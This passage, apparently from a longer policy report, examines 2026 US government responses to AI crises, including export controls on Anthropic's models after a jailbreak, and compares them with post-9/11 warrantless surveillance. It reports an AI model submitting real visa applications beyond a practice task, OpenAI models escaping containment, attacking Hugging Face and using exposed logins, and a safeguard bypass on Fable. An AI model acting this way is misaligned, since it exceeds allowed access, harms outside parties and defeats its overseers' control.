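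On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". He sent copies to Lutnick and the NSA director. His choice of recipients suggests that he thought the White House had made the decision and could reverse it. Budd was the only senator who signed the letter, and he had no direct way to compel an answer. The pause was still in force in November.

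Decisions by other parts of government also hurt the security agencies. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. They had been using the model to test the defences of military networks, and a government acting as a single rational actor would hardly have cut them off. If the NSA had controlled AI policy, it would presumably have prevented this.

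### The NSA asks for every model

The administration completed the voluntary framework at the start of August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting that week with leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The White House kept the framework private, which annoyed smaller developers. It also told companies that the framework would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This left a large gap in a scheme meant to give defenders early warning, since criminals can download those models too.

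Later that month, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, made his remark about wanting access to all AI models. He would not name the companies involved or say whether any of them had handed over an unreleased system. The voluntary programme may not have been fully working yet.

Halperin's idea of essence suggests that Kosiba's remark was less of a bid for control than it sounds. The NSA exists to break into foreign networks and to protect American ones. The New York Times has reported that the agency was experimenting with Mythos for both purposes, including checking how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks. An agency with that essence has good reason to want the models, but much less reason to want the job of deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough for the public, which would bring lawsuits, lobbyists and complaints from Congress.

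Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the NSA and other security agencies much of what they wanted. It directed them to form close partnerships with AI companies and to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Like the generals who got their own satellites in 1958, the security agencies had less need to take over a civilian agency's work. The June order gave the NSA part of that work anyway, and if Halperin is right, the NSA may devote little effort to it.

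### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. On 4 October Trump named the leaders of a task force to carry it out, called the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, lists four of them. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

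The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The White House then announced that companies must disclose such incidents immediately.

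At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Michael, a Pentagon official, to design the system through which companies will report breaches, hacks and other failures. This is the clearest gain for a security agency since the June order. The organisational process model does not explain the choice well, because two civilian bodies had more relevant experience. CAISI already dealt with these companies, and CISA already takes reports of cyberattacks. The simplest explanation is that Michael was one of the four people in charge, and none of the four came from CAISI or CISA.

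Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that outside experts worried CISA's absence could make it hard for the group to work with operators of critical infrastructure. Cairncross, who is helping Clayton run a working group on the accord, knows the subject, but his White House office is small and lacks CISA's regular contact with local utilities and hospitals.

CAISI meanwhile made a partial return. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing voluntary advice on preparing for AI incidents. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's announcement (2026) lists it as a partner. NIST normally writes voluntary guidance, so the organisational process model would predict that a standards agency would return this way. Later that month the company Scale released a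 benchmark for judging the risks of AI in chemistry, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as the first from Scale's partnership with CAISSI.

This recovery had limits. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, found that CAISI still had no permanent head and was still not publishing its research. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had resigned after a few months. According to two former officials, the White House had recently asked CAISI to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political staff might change or suppress its findings, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, because access to the president mainly helps agencies whose findings he is willing to hear.

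In early December the task force was less than halfway through its 120 days, which end in mid-February 2027. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, describes it as concentrating on existing law. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks had joined earlier in the year. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that the task force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report serious incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, so its claim deserves some caution, but the policy would suit a system that relies on companies to report their own incidents.

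### Security agencies or the White House?

By autumn, security officials held three important positions. The NSA director decided which models the testing scheme covered, a Pentagon under secretary was building the reporting system, and the head of American intelligence chaired the task force. Someone who had predicted in 2024 that the national security state would take charge could reasonably think they had been right.

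How these decisions were made points more towards the White House. It removed CAISI's head, rewrote the order, silenced CAISI and picked the task force's members. Transformer describes the decision to restrict Anthropic's models as the result of a struggle among people the president listened to, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. It also relays Politico's list of the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. They came from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House, and none from the NSA or CAISI.

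The security agencies were not united. While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, obtained exceptions that let it use the company's models. White House officials also disagreed with one another. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. The governmental politics model describes these disputes well, but the president's appointees were competing for his support, as Krasner would have expected.

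An official's job title can mislead, and Clayton's plans seem to draw more on his previous job than on his present one. He had never been a career intelligence officer, and in Trump's first term he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), he may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have long had such an organisation, supervised by the commission.

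So the White House made the decisions, and it often chose security officials to carry them out. The president's staff could sideline CAISI within weeks, which is further evidence against relying on a technical body. Premise 4 looks doubtful for any agency whose approval isn't required.

A civilian regulator might have done better than CAISI. The FTC can investigate companies and sue them for deceiving consumers, and its chairman got a place in the task force's leadership, while CAISI got none. This is weak evidence, because Kupor also got a place, and his personnel office has no power over AI companies. Trump may have chosen people he trusted. But the task force intends to rely on existing law, so it needs someone who can enforce it, and neither Clayton nor Michael has any general power to do that.

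The three security positions may also outlast the people who created them. If companies spend a year sending their incident reports to a Pentagon-designed system, they will train staff and write contracts around it, and a later president who wanted civilians to run it would face the switching costs that Pierson describes. These costs are still low, since Michael only began designing the system in October. The space programme passed from ARPA to NASA after a similarly short period of military control, but Eisenhower wanted that transfer, and Trump has given no sign that he wants civilians to run the reporting system.

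## Emergency powers already in law: the June 2026 export controls

The White House could silence CAISI with an instruction because CAISI is part of the government, but it needs legal authority to stop a private company from selling a product. When officials wanted two Anthropic models off the market on 12 June 2026, no federal law dealt specifically with dangerous AI models, so they used export control law. This is the most direct test so far of premise 2, that leaders mostly use what already exists.

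### What the law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences. As Fergusson, Kerr and Casey explain in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the Defense Department helps evaluate applications, and the Act, unlike earlier export-control statutes, has no expiry date.

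BIS can avoid the delay of writing a regulation by sending a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

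Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two provisions. One, in the U.S. Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Several departments, including Defense, are supposed to identify these technologies together through a process that includes public comment. The other is a BIS rule about exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS normally refuses licence applications under that rule.

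Neither provision requires officials to show a company their evidence. Another section of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which usually requires agencies to consult the public and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. Companies can still argue that an official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on those grounds on 23 June.

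The legal case against the letter was respectable. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this advice is still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. In *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock said the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote it before the letter became public. Lawfare later listed him as a member of Anthropic's staff.

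Officials had two other emergency statutes to consider. One, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), lets a president who declares a national emergency over a largely foreign threat block transactions with foreigners. The Treasury uses it for sanctions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls IEEPA an even weaker basis for the order, partly because it protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The essay treats this protection as a limit that export-control law lacks. But the interim-controls provision Lutnick cited bars controls on anything IEEPA exempts, so the same objection may apply to his letter.

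The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president collect information from industry and make companies put government orders ahead of other work. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from developers of the largest AI models. It exists mainly to get things made, so it is an awkward way to take a product off the market. An export-control letter needed no declaration of emergency and took effect the same afternoon.

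### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that wanted to find flaws in their own software. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards to stop people using it for hacking.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were bad before either model came out. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get the first version of Mythos. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials threatened Anthropic with export controls, though a source close to Anthropic said it cut off the customer without needing a threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington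 Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection. By the release, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks.

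On Thursday 11 June, during a call about another matter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that the company's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. The officials referred Jassy to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that the safeguards could fail, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

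The two sides disagree about what happened next. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* describes about a day of efforts involving Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, cited an unexplained "national security threat", and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same things.

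Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred Anthropic from providing either model to any foreign person anywhere without a licence, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everybody. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick was acting at President Trump's direction, and when Amodei called to say that the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

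### How access came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA both said its changes were not good enough, so it made more. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

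Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It adds that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment seems at odds with CAISI's rejection of the first changes, although safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one technique.

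CAISI's tests before the release seem to have had little effect, but its opinion mattered a good deal afterwards. Anthropic could not sell the models freely until the Commerce Department was satisfied, and the department was taking CAISI's advice into account. A technical body can evidently have influence when an official with legal power waits for its advice, but nothing obliged Lutnick to wait.

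The government restricted OpenAI by request rather than by letter, asking it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). An unnamed developer quoted by Mayer Brown, evidently OpenAI, called this a "short-term step" and expected a broader release within weeks. On 3 July the model was still on hold. OpenAI was having daily technical discussions with officials, who had no settled timetable or standard for approving it. One person familiar with the Anthropic letter had already called it a "de-facto licensing regime".

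### Was the shutdown justified?

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said the administration acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix a serious flaw. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for BIS, denied that the decision was based on a phone call. S&P Global quotes him as saying it was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the unit that does such assessments. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials were also worried because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this concern during the talks about the jailbreak.

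The best defence of the export-control order rests on its timing. A credible company had reported a flaw in the safeguards around the most capable hacking model in the world, the NSA had confirmed it, and the developer would not withdraw the model. The voluntary review scheme set up by the June executive order was ten days old and did not yet work. Customers can recover from an 18-day outage more easily than a hospital can recover from a serious attack. Stopping Fable for a few days was defensible given what officials knew that Friday.

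Later evidence weakened the case for the controls. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but cybersecurity experts who wrote to the administration also said that other leading models had the same problem. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. If these experts are right, defenders lost a useful tool when Fable went offline, while attackers were barely hindered. Officials could have learned most of this within days, so the need for speed does not justify the full 18 days.

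Critics also objected to how officials made the decision. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, called the process "vibe policymaking" that lacked a clear standard or public explanation. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* described export control as the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, predicted something like this on 26 May, after Trump postponed his executive order. They argued that opponents of even a voluntary process were choosing "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation later. When a serious AI cyber threat arrived, they wrote, the country would have only what a White House under great pressure could "cook up in short order". They were right about the haste, and the export-control order once again depended on a few calls. But officials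 used an existing power, which BIS had applied to chip sales, and extended it to a chatbot, as we would expect from both premise 2 and the garbage can model.

### What a regulator could have ordered

Suppose Congress had already created a civilian AI regulator with emergency powers of its own. In Rasser's proposal, the regulator would have 72 hours to check a specific claim against the results of its earlier tests. It could then issue a temporary order in proportion to the danger, and would owe the company written findings within 30 days. Several narrower orders would have been practical in June:

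| What worried officials | A narrower order | Why it was practical |
|---|---|---|
| People could get round Fable's safeguards | Fix the flaw by a deadline and monitor use in the meantime | Anthropic built a filter for it in under three weeks |
| A fix might take too long | Suspend Fable but leave Mythos 5 with vetted defenders | Anthropic already offered the two models separately |
| A China-linked group might have Mythos | Cut off named customers | Anthropic had already cut off one at the government's request |
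| Other companies' models might be as dangerous | Publish one technical threshold for all developers | Mayer Brown says BIS could do this under existing rules |

The second row matters most for cybersecurity. Amazon's report was about bypassing Fable's safeguards, and Mythos 5 users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so the report gave officials little reason to take Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it to protect themselves.

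Some evidence suggests that the White House would have used a narrower order. It first demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and a regulator could have issued a binding instruction to fix the jailbreak. One White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied".

But Lutnick had considerable discretion. He could have limited his letter to Fable, to named customers, or to the countries in the military-intelligence rule. Two weeks later, he used the same power to exempt trusted partners. Some officials also distrusted Anthropic for reasons unrelated to the jailbreak, and the NSA had wanted controls before Amazon called. A new regulator would not have changed any of this. Unless Congress had also taken AI models out of export-control law, an impatient president could still have told Lutnick to send his letter.

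Rasser's 72-hour timetable might also have been too slow. A review that began with Jassy's call would have ended on Sunday, but the White House acted on Friday. A regulator would probably need the power to pause a release for those three days to have a good chance of making the decision itself.

### A civilian department acting for security reasons

BIS, part of the civilian Commerce Department, fits the definition of a civilian regulator, though it regulates exports rather than AI. Premise 4 held in a narrow sense in June, because the president used BIS instead of the Pentagon.

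The order came with few of the usual benefits of civilian control. It relied on national security law, the NSA checked the evidence and helped decide when the fixes were adequate, and the public learned what the letter contained only when Bloomberg published it four days later. Legion sued after the models had been off for eleven days. Whether the government must publish its reasons and face quick court review depends on the statute, and Congress had exempted export controls from most such requirements years earlier. An AI regulator with the same exemptions could act in much the same way.

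### The attack on Hugging Face

Rep. Lieu's office says in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July operated unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four other services. It adds that a person who did this would have committed a felony. The Fable jailbreak, by contrast, had led to no known attack.

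Yet no order against OpenAI like the one against Anthropic became public. Redwood Research and METR, which did the outside evaluation, are private organisations and cannot compel a company to hand over records. The police can investigate break-ins under ordinary computer-crime law, but no US body investigates AI accidents the way federal investigators examine plane crashes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures that summer. At an event in August, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient", and called for mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents (LawAI, 2026).

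The available powers explain much of the contrast. Export controls govern who gets access to a technology, and Anthropic was selling Fable to foreigners. OpenAI's models caused harm from inside the company before any release, and the voluntary scheme covered only releases. Premise 2 therefore seems to explain inaction as well as action, since a government with no suitable power may do very little even after real harm.

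The law does not fully explain the difference between the two cases, because Lutnick could have written to OpenAI about its foreign employees' access to the models, as he had to Anthropic. OpenAI was also on much better terms with the White House. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in June, while Amodei sat across the table. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from the law and how much from politics.

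## Bypassing a legal check: warrantless surveillance after 9/11

In October 2001, 23 days after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush bypassed the court that existed to approve the wiretapping he wanted. A statute dealt directly with such wiretapping, and Congress had written that there was no other lawful way to do it. In June 2026, by contrast, officials stretched an old law to cover something its drafters had not had in mind. Bush's decision is the hardest case for premise 4, that leaders in a crisis would use a civilian body and not bypass it.

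Most of the public evidence comes from the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of five agencies, including the Justice Department, the CIA and the NSA. Congress ordered them to investigate, and in July 2009 they produced a short *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* and a longer classified report. After The New York Times sued for the longer report, the Justice Department's inspector general announced the release of a partly declassified version.

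### The law and its court

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after decades in which presidents of both parties had wiretapped Americans without warrants in the name of security. Officials who want to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes must normally apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges who meet in secret and usually hear only from the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), officials must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or is about to use, the phone line or other facility they want to tap. Terrorist groups count as foreign powers.

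In an emergency, FISA let the attorney general start a wiretap before applying to the court, but only after determining that the application would meet the court's standard. The original law required the application within 24 hours, and Congress extended the deadline to 72 hours in December 2001. A separate clause let the president wiretap without a court order for 15 days after Congress declared war.

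The law also made FISA and the ordinary criminal wiretap statutes the "exclusive means" of conducting this kind of surveillance. Officials who wiretapped without statutory authority committed a crime.

The court almost never refused a surveillance application. According to the Justice Department's annual reports to Congress, it approved about 13,000 between 1979 and 2000, including 1,012 in 2000 alone, and did not refuse one outright until 2003. Critics called the court a rubber stamp, while its defenders said government lawyers dropped or repaired weak applications before any judge saw them. Either way, the White House had little reason to fear that the court would turn down requests to wiretap suspected terrorists.

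### How the programme began

General Michael Hayden, the director of the NSA, at first used his existing powers to expand the agency's collection under an executive order that mostly covers foreign communications. Vice President Dick Cheney then asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, whether the NSA could do more. Hayden said it could not without new authority. Tenet asked what he would do with it, and Hayden and his staff worked out what would be useful and technically possible. According to Hayden, Cheney's lawyer, David Addington, drafted a presidential authorisation based on their conclusions, and Bush signed it on 4 October.

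The authorisation let the NSA intercept calls and emails without a court order if there was probable cause to believe that one of the parties was engaged in international terrorism. It also let the agency collect metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) in bulk. Its wording covered calls that began and ended inside the United States. According to the inspectors general, Hayden did not realise this until Addington mentioned it. Hayden said he told Addington that the NSA would not collect such calls, because it was a foreign intelligence agency and any case strong enough to justify collecting them might as well go to the court.

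Hayden defended the programme mainly on grounds of speed. Applications to the court needed separate reviews by several agencies, and even the emergency procedure involved checks before a wiretap could start. Those delays are a reasonable complaint when the NSA has just discovered a terrorist's phone number, but they do not explain the bulk collection of metadata. Nobody had yet shown that FISA allowed bulk collection, and a faster court would not have solved that problem.

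John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, supplied the legal theory. His first opinion directly supporting the programme is dated 2 November 2001, four weeks after Bush signed the authorisation. Yoo argued that Congress could not restrict the president's constitutional power, as commander-in-chief, to conduct searches that protect national security. On this view, FISA was only a "safe harbor", a procedure that presidents could use if they wanted certainty that they were acting legally.

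The 15-day clause suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and decided to give presidents only a short exemption, but Yoo did not mention it. He also did not discuss the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, the usual example of a president exceeding his wartime powers. In January 2009 the Justice Department disowned Yoo's claim that FISA did not clearly restrict the president.

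Bush could have asked Congress to change the law. In the days after the attacks, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment that would let the president conduct surveillance without a court order. On 20 September the NSA's general counsel wrote to the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, asking whether the idea had merit. The inspectors general found no reply and could not determine why the idea went no further.

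Gonzales told reporters in December 2005 that members of Congress had advised the administration that amending FISA would be difficult, if not impossible. That may have been true later, but it is hard to believe about the autumn of 2001, when Congress readily loosened other parts of FISA in the PATRIOT Act. Secrecy better explains why the administration did not ask Congress for an amendment, since a public debate would have revealed to al-Qaeda something about how the NSA was looking for it. Yoo's theory that the president did not need permission probably mattered too, because asking for it would have weakened that claim.

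Premise 2 therefore held, but in a way its supporters would not welcome. Bush relied on an agency that was ready to act and bypassed the court that was supposed to supervise it.

### Who was told

The White House decided who could know about the programme. In its first year and a half, only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI knew of it: Yoo, Attorney General John Ashcroft, and James Baker, who ran the office that took FISA applications to the court. Yoo's supervisor did not know. The NSA's inspector general learned of the programme only in August 2002, after Hayden persuaded the White House to allow it.

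Four members of Congress, the leaders of the two intelligence committees, were briefed on the programme on 25 October 2001. Hayden said that no member suggested stopping it at any of the briefings. But these members had no way to consult outside experts, and they could not tell voters about the programme because the law forbade them to reveal it.

The court found out in January 2002, after Baker came across strange, unattributed language connected with a FISA application. Ashcroft told the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, about the programme and stressed that he was not asking the court to approve it. For the next four years, only two of the court's judges knew about it, Lamberth and his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly.

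The court's judges still had some influence, because the government needed their approval for its ordinary wiretaps. Lamberth insisted on handling every application that contained information from the programme. Kollar-Kotelly made the Justice Department remove such information, and wanted to know if the rest of the application was too weak without it. The judges could not stop the programme, but they could limit the use of its results in the applications they reviewed. A regulator that already did routine business with an agency might have similar influence after a president bypassed the regulator on a larger question.

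### The revolt of March 2004

After Yoo left in 2003, Patrick Philbin, one of his successors, noticed that Yoo had left out the 15-day clause. Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, agreed that the legal analysis was flawed, and both concluded that Yoo had also not accurately described some of the NSA's activities. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, came to share their view.

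They had an opportunity because each authorisation lasted only 30 to 60 days, though renewal had long been a formality. Each time, the CIA wrote a new threat assessment that ended with a paragraph recommending that the surveillance continue. The White House had originally supplied that paragraph, and no CIA director ever refused to sign an assessment. But the attorney general also certified each renewal as lawful. No statute required this certification, but Gonzales said it mattered partly because it reassured the NSA and the private companies that were helping.

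The next renewal was due on 11 March 2004. Ashcroft accepted the lawyers' concerns on 4 March and fell seriously ill the same day, leaving Comey in charge. On 9 March Cheney warned Comey that refusing to recertify the programme would risk thousands of lives. The following evening, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft in intensive care. Comey later testified that Ashcroft repeated his objections and then pointed out that Comey, not he, had the authority to decide.

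Bush signed the renewal the next morning without the Justice Department's approval. Gonzales certified it instead, and the text now stated that the president's powers as commander-in-chief displaced any conflicting law, including FISA. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 March, the FBI director, Robert Mueller, wrote that he had to withdraw the FBI from the programme after "reviewing the plain language of the FISA statute". Bush met Comey and Mueller later that day, and on 17 March he decided to change some activities and end others that the lawyers thought had no legal basis. Later disclosures showed that the main dispute was over the bulk collection of internet metadata.

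The lawyers neither demanded nor got everything they wanted. Comey let the FBI keep cooperating after Goldsmith advised that the president's view of the law bound the whole executive branch. The NSA also kept intercepting calls and emails without court orders. Goldsmith and Philbin argued that Congress had effectively authorised the interceptions when it approved military force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. That is a strained reading, because Congress amended FISA a few weeks after that vote without creating such an exemption. But it was a retreat from Yoo's position, since the administration was now looking for a statute that permitted the programme.

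### The return to the court

The government moved the programme under the court in three parts, over two and a half years:

| What the NSA collected | First court order | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Internet metadata in bulk | July 2004 | The NSA ended the collection in 2011 |
| Telephone metadata in bulk | May 2006 | Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 |
| International calls and emails | January 2007 | Congress replaced individual court orders with a looser system |

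To justify collecting the internet metadata, the government relied on a part of FISA meant for devices that record whom a particular person contacts. Kollar-Kotelly accepted this novel reading in July 2004 but added restrictions, including requirements that the NSA log every search and not treat anyone as suspicious solely because of speech protected by the First Amendment. The court later found that, from the first day of the order, the NSA had violated limits the agency itself had proposed. Kollar-Kotelly reluctantly renewed the permission.

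The second and third moves came after the New York Times revealed in December 2005 that the NSA was intercepting Americans' international communications without warrants. Bush confirmed it the next day. The inspectors general concluded that the government asked for an order covering telephone metadata in May 2006 mainly because of outside events, including an expected USA Today story about that part of the programme. The government relied on the PATRIOT Act's wider power to demand business records.

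The court eventually resisted. In January 2007 one judge approved orders for intercepting calls and emails, and Bush let his last authorisation expire. But in April another judge, Roger Vinson, refused to renew the order covering foreign targets on the same terms. In an opinion that the government declassified years later, he held that FISA required a judge, rather than NSA staff, to decide whether there was probable cause for each phone number or address.

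This time the administration asked Congress to change the law, and Congress quickly passed the Protect America Act in August 2007. The Act let the government conduct surveillance from inside the United States, without individual court orders, on people reasonably believed to be abroad. It expired in early 2008, and the FISA Amendments Act replaced it that July. Under Section 702 of the new Act, the court approved general procedures for up to a year at a time, and intelligence officials chose the individual targets. The targets had to be foreigners abroad, but the NSA also collected what Americans said to them.

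The inspectors general concluded that the 2008 Act gave the government even broader authority to intercept international communications than it had under the part of the programme that Bush had acknowledged. The Act also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help. In return, Congress restated that FISA was the exclusive means for such surveillance, kept a role for the FISA court and ordered the inspectors general to investigate the programme.

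### Section 702 after its 2026 deadline

Section 702 is no longer in force, although the surveillance continues. Congress had renewed it several times, most recently in late April 2026, when it extended it to 12 June (Worcester, 2026, *Spy Power Lapses Amid Standoff Over Trump's Intel Pick*). President Trump then lost many Democrats' support for renewal by choosing Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, as acting director of national intelligence. Some members of both parties also wanted officials to get a warrant before searching the data for Americans' communications. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House failed to pass a short extension on 11 June and then left for a recess.

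The court had approved another year of surveillance in March, and the law lets existing orders run until they expire, so the NSA can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. After that it would generally need an individual court order for each target whose communications it wanted to collect inside the country. That would be a large change, since Michigan Public (2026) reports that the programme covers hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year and that, according to the government, over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

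Section 702 was still expired on 20 November, but Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner are trying to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden opposes any renewal without major reforms. He told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to getting them.

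Shortly before the deadline, two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order could lawfully cover only surveillance that FISA does not regulate, which mostly takes place abroad. If it went further, it would repeat what Bush did in 2001. There is no public sign that the administration has done this, but it has not yet lost any intelligence that would give it a reason to.

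### Did the law fail?

On a pessimistic reading, FISA failed when it mattered most. It had a 23-year-old court, an emergency procedure, an exclusivity clause and criminal penalties, but a few officials secretly set them all aside, and no one went to prison. When a judge eventually insisted on the old rules, Congress changed them within months, giving the government more power than it had claimed in the part of the programme it publicly acknowledged.

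On an optimistic reading, FISA limited the damage. It gave Philbin, Goldsmith, Comey and Mueller a specific law to cite when they told the president that he was breaking the law. It also provided an existing legal process that the programme could be brought under. Before FISA, the NSA and its predecessors had copied international telegrams without warrants for about thirty years, from 1945 to 1975. After 2001, the whole programme was under court orders within about five years, partly because of newspaper reporting. Congress and the courts could then restrict it further. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the PATRIOT Act had never authorised the bulk collection of telephone records, and Congress ended the practice.

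Both readings are right, but about different periods. The law had almost no effect on what the White House did in the first weeks, though Hayden's refusal to collect domestic calls is a partial exception. It had a substantial effect over the following years. The argument for an AI regulator is mostly about the first weeks of a crisis, so the case counts heavily against the strict form of premise 4. A check that worked after a few years might still be worth having if AI decisions were as easy to reverse as surveillance orders, but a government that hands a stolen-model investigation or a powerful new system to a security agency may make choices that nobody can undo a few years later.

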